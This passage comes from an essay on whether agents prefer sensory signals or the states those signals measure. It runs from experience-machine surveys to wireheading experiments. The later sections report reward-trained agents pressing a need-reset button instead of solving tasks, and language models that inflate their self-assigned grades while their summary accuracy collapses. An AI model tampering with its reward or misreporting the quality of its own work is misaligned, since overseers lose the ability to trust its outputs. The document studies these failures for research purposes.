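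Schwartenbeck and colleagues mention the theory of incentive salience, which holds that people with addictions come to want a drug compulsively without liking it. If so, the drug no longer gives them an observation they prefer, which would be a problem for any account that explains drug use by preferred sensations. The worked example, in which the drug always makes the signal read Full, would then describe the start of a habit better than its later stages.

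### The rubber hand

In the rubber hand illusion, which Kulveit described to Filan, people come to feel that an artificial hand is theirs. Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen introduced the procedure in 1998. The illusion depends largely on timing, as it was much weaker in their control condition, where the brush strokes on the rubber hand and the hidden real hand were out of time. When people pointed to their hidden hand without looking after the illusion, they pointed too far towards the rubber hand, and the error was larger for those who had felt the illusion for longer.

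The rubber hand illusion involves vision, touch and the sense of where the real arm is. The experimenter makes vision and touch agree, and together they outweigh the sense of arm position, which is the only accurate one of the three. As with a drug that is also a stimulant, the false signal reaches a second sense. Here the synchronised touch makes the illusion more convincing.

Knowing the truth doesn't remove the illusion, since participants can see that the hand is rubber and still flinch when a knife comes near it. The model a person uses for reasoning can therefore represent a signal as false while the model that controls their muscles still represents it as true. But nobody in these experiments accepts the false hand because they want it. The illusion is evidence that the model can be wrong about a hidden state, which limits the protection that state preferences offer against false signals.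 It is only weak evidence about which kind of preference people have.

### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) asks whether readers would plug into a machine that could give them any experiences they liked. Once inside, they would believe the experiences were real. The machine is a delusion box that rewrites every signal and keeps its user alive. Nozick thought people would refuse because they want more than good experiences, and many philosophers took this as a decisive argument against theories on which well-being depends only on a person's mental states.

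In surveys, most people refuse Nozick's experience machine. Dan Weijers gave different versions of the scenario to first-year philosophy and marketing students in August 2012. He reports in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013) that 66 of the 79 students who read Nozick's version (84 percent) chose reality.

Felipe De Brigard reversed the question in a 2010 paper by asking people whether they would leave a simulated life. In the scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program and asks whether you would like to unplug. De Brigard gave different versions to groups of 24 students. When real life meant a maximum-security prison, only three chose it. When a version emphasised that life outside would be very different, 59 percent wanted to stay connected. In 2011, Basil Smith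 ran a similar version with a more varied sample from two countries, and 71 percent wanted to stay. De Brigard attributed such answers to status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for keeping things as they are. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he still argues that this bias and an aversion to risk may explain why people refuse Nozick's machine.

The prison result is weak evidence by itself, since people can value reality and still not want to spend their lives in prison. Kazez (2012), in *Experience Machine Survey*, objected that even the pleasanter versions are not exact reversals of Nozick's. Nozick offers the life of your dreams in exchange for leaving reality, so the reverse should offer the life of your dreams in exchange for leaving the machine. Smith objected that De Brigard's students would lose their friends and family by unplugging, and his own experiments suggested that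 this exaggerates the apparent bias. He also doubted that anyone filling in a survey can enter the state of mind of someone facing such a choice. Weijers accepts that the imbalance matters but thinks some bias remains. *The Experience Machine*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also discusses the "expertise objection" that trained philosophers' judgments should count for more than those of the students in these surveys.

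Weijers tried to remove the distortions one by one. Reducing irrelevant factors, such as worries about whether the machine would work, lowered the share who chose reality by 16 percentage points. Having students choose for a stranger instead of themselves lowered it by another 12. In the last version, the stranger had already spent half of his life in the machine without knowing it, so neither option was the status quo, and the share fell by 12 more. About 44 percent then chose reality, compared with 84 percent in Nozick's version. An earlier run of the last two versions also found a difference of about 12 points. Weijers concludes that his least biased scenario provides no strong evidence for or against theories based only on mental states.

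Why people refuse to plug into the experience machine matters as much as how many refuse when we are trying to tell observation preferences from state preferences. An agent with preferences only over its observations should plug in, because the machine supplies better observations than life does. An agent with preferences over its own beliefs should also plug in if it judges a plan by the beliefs it expects to have, because the machine would make it believe its experiences are real. A person who refuses must therefore either have some preference about the actual state of the world or dislike the thought of being deceived so much that the thought alone puts them off plugging in.

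The second explanation needs only preferences over observations, if we count the unpleasant feeling as something the person observes in their own body. But the feeling ends when the machine starts, and the benefits continue. Suppose the foraging animal would feel dread for one day before starting on its drug, and that its preferences give a day of dread a probability of 0.1 and a day without it 0.9. The day of dread is therefore about 2.2 nats worse than a day without it. The drug is better than foraging by 0.048 nats a day, so it makes up for the dread in about 46 days. An agent that looked further ahead than that would plug in despite its dislike of deception. The explanation works only for people who plan over short periods or who answer the survey according to how the idea makes them feel at the time. Many respondents may do that, which is close to Smith's complaint about surveys.

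The status quo effect is weaker evidence against state preferences than it seems. Someone who refuses Nozick's machine keeps their friends and projects, and so does someone who stays in De Brigard's. If a preference for friends is a preference for whatever plays the role of friends in a person's model, as Hohwy's argument implies, the same goal explains both choices without a status quo bias. Smith's finding that relationships affect the results fits this reading, but the reading can't explain why a smaller share of people chose reality for Boris when only his history changed.

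The Boris case is also the best test of the dread explanation, because the students who chose for him were not going to be deceived themselves. About 44 percent still thought he should live in reality, even though he would never have found out, while slightly more than half chose the machine for him. Some of those who chose reality may have felt uneasy on his behalf, but the rest were judging his actual situation, not anything he or they would experience. Some people therefore seem to have preferences over states, at least for other people, but these surveys give no reason to think that everyone does, and the students' answers had no consequences for their own lives.

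## What artificial agents do when they can alter their own signals

Researchers have to infer what rats and students want from what they choose, but the designer of an artificial agent specifies its preferences. An experimenter could therefore build two active inference agents that differ only in whether they prefer a sensor reading or the condition it measures, and give both a way to falsify the reading. No published simulation appears to do this. The nearest evidence comes from active inference agents that can't alter their own sensory signals but whose preferences change with experience, and from agents trained by reward that can set the reward themselves.

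### Agents that learn to prefer what happens to them

Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, tested agents on a frozen lake, a grid of nine squares with a Frisbee on one square and a hole in another. The agent observes its position and a score, which is positive at the Frisbee and negative in the hole. The score is just another observation to the agent, and it matters only because the designer made the agent prefer it. With a strong fixed preference for the positive score, the agent averaged 99.9 points out of 100. When the Frisbee and the hole swapped places from time to time, it still averaged 98.9, while three reward-trained agents averaged between 64 and 66. The agent cannot alter the score in this task, so preferring the signal does no harm here.

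The team then removed the fixed preferences and let the agent learn its own. The agent starts out indifferent between the possible scores and counts how often it receives each one. The larger a score's share of the count, the more the agent prefers it. Some agents happened to fall into the hole early on and came to prefer falling in, while others happened to reach the Frisbee and came to prefer that. In the team's words, the hole-seeking agent concludes that it is "the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes".

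In a further ten runs the agent also had to learn what it would observe on each square. This made every square attractive at first, because each offered something to learn, but after five trials the agent went straight to the hole. (The description of these runs is inconsistent. A later paragraph has the agent preferring the goal squares towards the end of each episode.)

Such a preference can form quickly. Suppose each of the three scores, positive, negative and neutral, starts with a count of one, and the agent falls into the hole five times. Its preference for the negative score is now 6/8 and for the positive score 1/8. Falling in again has a risk of 0.29 nats, against 2.08 for fetching the Frisbee, so an agent that sampled its plans according to these risks would pick the hole six times as often.

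The hole-seeking agent makes its goals and observations agree in a different way. It changes what it wants and leaves the signal and the condition that produces it unchanged. It deceives nobody, because its senses are accurate and it knows it is in a hole. A fixed prior is meant to prevent this change in goals.

Learned preferences could still keep the foraging animal off the drug. Suppose it forages for a long time, succeeds seven times in ten, and learns its preference from its gut readings. Its preference for Full settles at 0.7, so foraging has an expected free energy of zero, while the drug's is −ln 0.7, or 0.357. The animal avoids the drug because the drug would always give a reading of Full, and the animal has learned to expect hunger three times in ten.

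The protection depends on what the animal experiences first. If it begins with one count each for Full and Empty and then spends seven days drugged, its preference for Full reaches 8/9, just above the 0.885 at which the drug starts to beat foraging. Every further dose strengthens the preference and makes the drug more attractive.

Sajid's team holds that an active inference agent succeeds if it settles into a consistent way of behaving and persists, so they do not regard the hole-seeker as a failure. That may be a reasonable account of how a creature finds its niche, but it does not help a designer who wanted the agent to get the Frisbee.

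Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, extended the method to agents that see images. Their agent, Pepper, first trains a neural network to model its environment from random behaviour. The network then stays fixed while the agent updates its preferences after each episode. One version learns preferences over hidden states and the other over a reward signal that it treats as an observation, so the experiment comes close to comparing the two kinds of preference.

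On a larger frozen lake with a fixed map, the agents with state preferences stayed in a small area. They ranged more widely when the map changed occasionally. When it changed at every step, they ignored the map and went straight to one of two favourite places. The agents with reward preferences mostly came to prefer ordinary ice, which covered most of the lake.

In a three-dimensional room with grey walls and coloured floor tiles, both versions of Pepper learned to prefer looking at the grey walls, and agents that started next to a wall didn't move. This resembles the camera robot's behaviour in front of its tartan flag, but that robot had a fixed standard for what counted as a good picture, whereas Pepper learned to prefer the wall by seeing it often.

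This result qualifies the case for state preferences. A target over hidden states keeps the foraging animal off the drug because someone has assigned a high probability to being fed. Pepper's target instead assigns high probability to the states the agent has been in most often, so the agent would prefer to be drugged if those were drugged states. Pepper's designers say the method would be wrong for a self-driving car, or anything else people need to control, unless someone supervised the learning of precise preferences. The alternative is to fix the target beforehand, as Torresan and colleagues did when they compared hard and soft goals.

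### Agents that can set their own reward

Experiments in which the agent can falsify its own signal have mostly used agents that maximise reward. *AIXIjs* includes a grid with a tile where the agent can modify its own sensors, so that every later observation carries the largest reward the software can represent. That reward is about 10¹⁶, far more than the agent could earn honestly. The tile illustrates Ring and Orseau's argument about the reward-seeker. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) used the same software to classify the ways agents can wirehead when they are partly embedded in their environment, meaning that they can reason about and modify some of their own parts.

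Unlimited reward makes tampering an easy choice, so one remedy is to limit the reward a signal can give. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested this with a signal modelled on bodily needs. The agent has three needs that grow over time, for new views, for picking things up and for opening doors. It earns reward by relieving them, but the total reward from relief can't exceed the level of need at the start of an episode, which is worth 0.75. The agent also earns reward for the real task, which is to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Metoyer then turned an otherwise useless action into a button that resets all three needs to zero.

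Agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, solved the task in 71 of 80 runs without the button and in 2 of 80 with it. In a second maze, they succeeded in 20 of 20 runs without the button and in none of 20 with it.

These agents look like Olds's rats, but Metoyer attributes their behavior to the algorithm failing to learn the task, and shows that they were not choosing relief over it. On each of the 200 layouts he checked, the best plan he found with the button pressed it once or twice, also solved the task, and earned at least 1.46, while the trained agents earned about 0.7. They behaved almost at random, and when needs grew slowly they pressed the button on 6 to 10 percent of steps, compared with 14 percent for purely random choice. The needs normally help agents learn the task, since agents with needs but no button learned it more reliably than agents rewarded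 only for the task. With the button available, the signal presumably stopped guiding them.

Charging for the button repaired the damage:

| Cost of each press | Runs that solved the task | Share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

Metoyer wrote down his hypotheses before each main round of training and reports that 9 of the 23 failed. One of the failed hypotheses was that a cost of 0.1 would not be enough. He compared the trained agents with the best plans only after the experiments had finished.

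An active inference agent with an accurate model would probably not fail in this way, because it would compare plans in advance and find the one that both presses the button and opens the door, like the foraging animal's plan to eat and also take the drug. Metoyer's simulation also has no equivalent of the animal's stomach. A need in it is only a number, which the button really does reduce, so an agent that wanted its needs relieved would press the button as readily as one that wanted a signal of relief.

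Metoyer also reviews other tests of tampering. Osei trained a neural network that collected nearly the maximum reward by exploiting a cheap sensor but never achieved the true objective. Çağatan and Zhao tested language models in text versions of the AI-safety gridworlds, a set of small test environments, and found that training locked the models into locally rewarding strategies before they discovered safer ones.

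### Language models that grade their own work

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, distinguish wireheading from ordinary reward hacking. In ordinary reward hacking, the agent exploits a measurement that works as designed but poorly reflects what the designer wanted. In wireheading, the agent manipulates the measurement itself by interfering with how the reward is computed or observed.

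Suppose an agent always has a manipulating action that produces the maximum observed reward of 1, while honest actions produce at most r, which is less than 1. The manipulating action then provably beats any honest action by at least 1 − r, however heavily the agent discounts the future. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker is in this position once it is certain that the delusion box exists.

The proof requires only a score that depends on observations, so it also covers an active inference agent that maximizes only pragmatic value, once the score is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Adding information gain breaks one of the proof's assumptions, because the agent then gains information from honest work that it doesn't gain from manipulation. The calculations for the foraging animal show how sharp its preference must be for it to choose the drug anyway.

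Africa and Ting then trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds, under one of three conditions:

| Condition | Does the model grade its own answer? | What sets the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external score |
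| Honest | Yes | An external score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The model receives the same instructions in the Honest and Selfgrade conditions, so the difference between them isolates the effect of controlling the reward. On summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the Control condition. The gap between its grades and its accuracy was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and about 0.55 in the Honest condition, where inflating the grade earned nothing. The link between grade and reward therefore accounts for about 0.37 of the gap.

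Inflation was much smaller, about 0.20, on film reviews, where the right answer is clear. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while inflating its grades, so a model can do the task and tamper with the measurement at the same time.

The drop in accuracy in the Selfgrade condition could occur even if the model does not understand that its grade is false. The quality of the summary has no effect on the reward, so training no longer pushes the model towards good summaries or bad ones. Training does make high grades more likely, because the algorithm reinforces whatever preceded a high reward, and a high grade always precedes a high reward.

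Africa and Ting conclude that separating the grade from the reward removes the immediate incentive for models of this size to inflate their grades. They warn that more capable models might still do so, for instance to influence whether people deploy them, and that the experiment could not detect this.

Results from reward-trained systems support one conclusion about active inference. If an agent's score depends only on a signal it can set, the score gives it no reason to care about the condition the signal measures. This follows from the form of the score, so it also holds for pragmatic value. The results can't show what an active inference agent would do, though. PPO and the language-model training adjust behaviour after the reward arrives, whereas an active inference agent predicts the effects of tampering before it acts, counts the value of information, and may have preferences over states.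 The experiments varied none of these features, so whether a reward-trained agent tampers with its signal is not evidence about whether curiosity or state preferences work as safeguards.

### The missing experiment

The closest proposal comes from Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*. They are building an active inference agent with three needs to investigate whether such an agent could have feelings. They predict that the agent will return to a place where it receives signals that used to accompany relief but no longer do, much as zebrafish return to places where experimenters have given them drugs with no nutritional value.

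They discuss how to interpret "putative results", so this remains a prediction. The agent would go there by mistake, because it inferred that relief was coming, like the animal whose model has no state for a false reading. They expect it to notice the mistake once the unmet need has grown large enough. Their test would not show whether an agent would still go there if it knew the signal was false.

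The simplest test of that question needs two versions of the foraging animal. Both have the correct model, including the sensor state, and equally strong preferences, but one prefers a sensor reading of Full and the other prefers to be fed. This should be easy to program, since *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) already simulates an agent with preferences over external states. That agent looks at a cue to learn which arm of a maze holds $1,000, then goes to collect it.

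The test also needs a harmless plant that leaves the animal hungry and its gut signal accurate, to measure how often an animal that samples its plans eats the wrong plant by chance. The table gives the predicted chance that each animal eats the plant on offer instead of foraging, with a preference of 0.9 as before.

| Chance that foraging succeeds | Prefers to read Full, offered the drug | Prefers to read Full, offered the harmless plant | Prefers to be fed, offered either plant |
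|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 47% | 9% | 9% |
| 0.7 | 51% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 14% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 72% | 22% | 22% |

The animal that prefers to be fed should treat the two plants alike, because both leave it hungry. The animal that prefers to read Full should eat the drug far more often than the harmless plant, and about 40 choices in each condition would be enough to show the difference. Adding a penalty for eating the drug, as Metoyer did with his button, would measure how strong the incentive is. When foraging succeeds three times in ten, the animal that prefers to read Full should accept a penalty of up to 0.93 nats to eat the drug.

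The experimenter should also record what the animal believes about its stomach. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) simulates agents that prioritise a bodily need by changing either the precision of its signals or their own preferences. It warns that both methods can produce the same survival, so behaviour alone may not reveal which one is at work.

If the animal has a correct model and calculates exactly, its behavior can be worked out in advance, and running the simulation would do little more than check the code. The simulation would be informative if the animal had to learn its hidden states with a neural network, as Pepper does. The network might form separate states for "fed" and "reads Full", or it might merge them because they nearly always occur together. If it merged them, even the animal meant to prefer being fed would eat the drug much more often than the harmless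 plant, and its recorded beliefs would show why.
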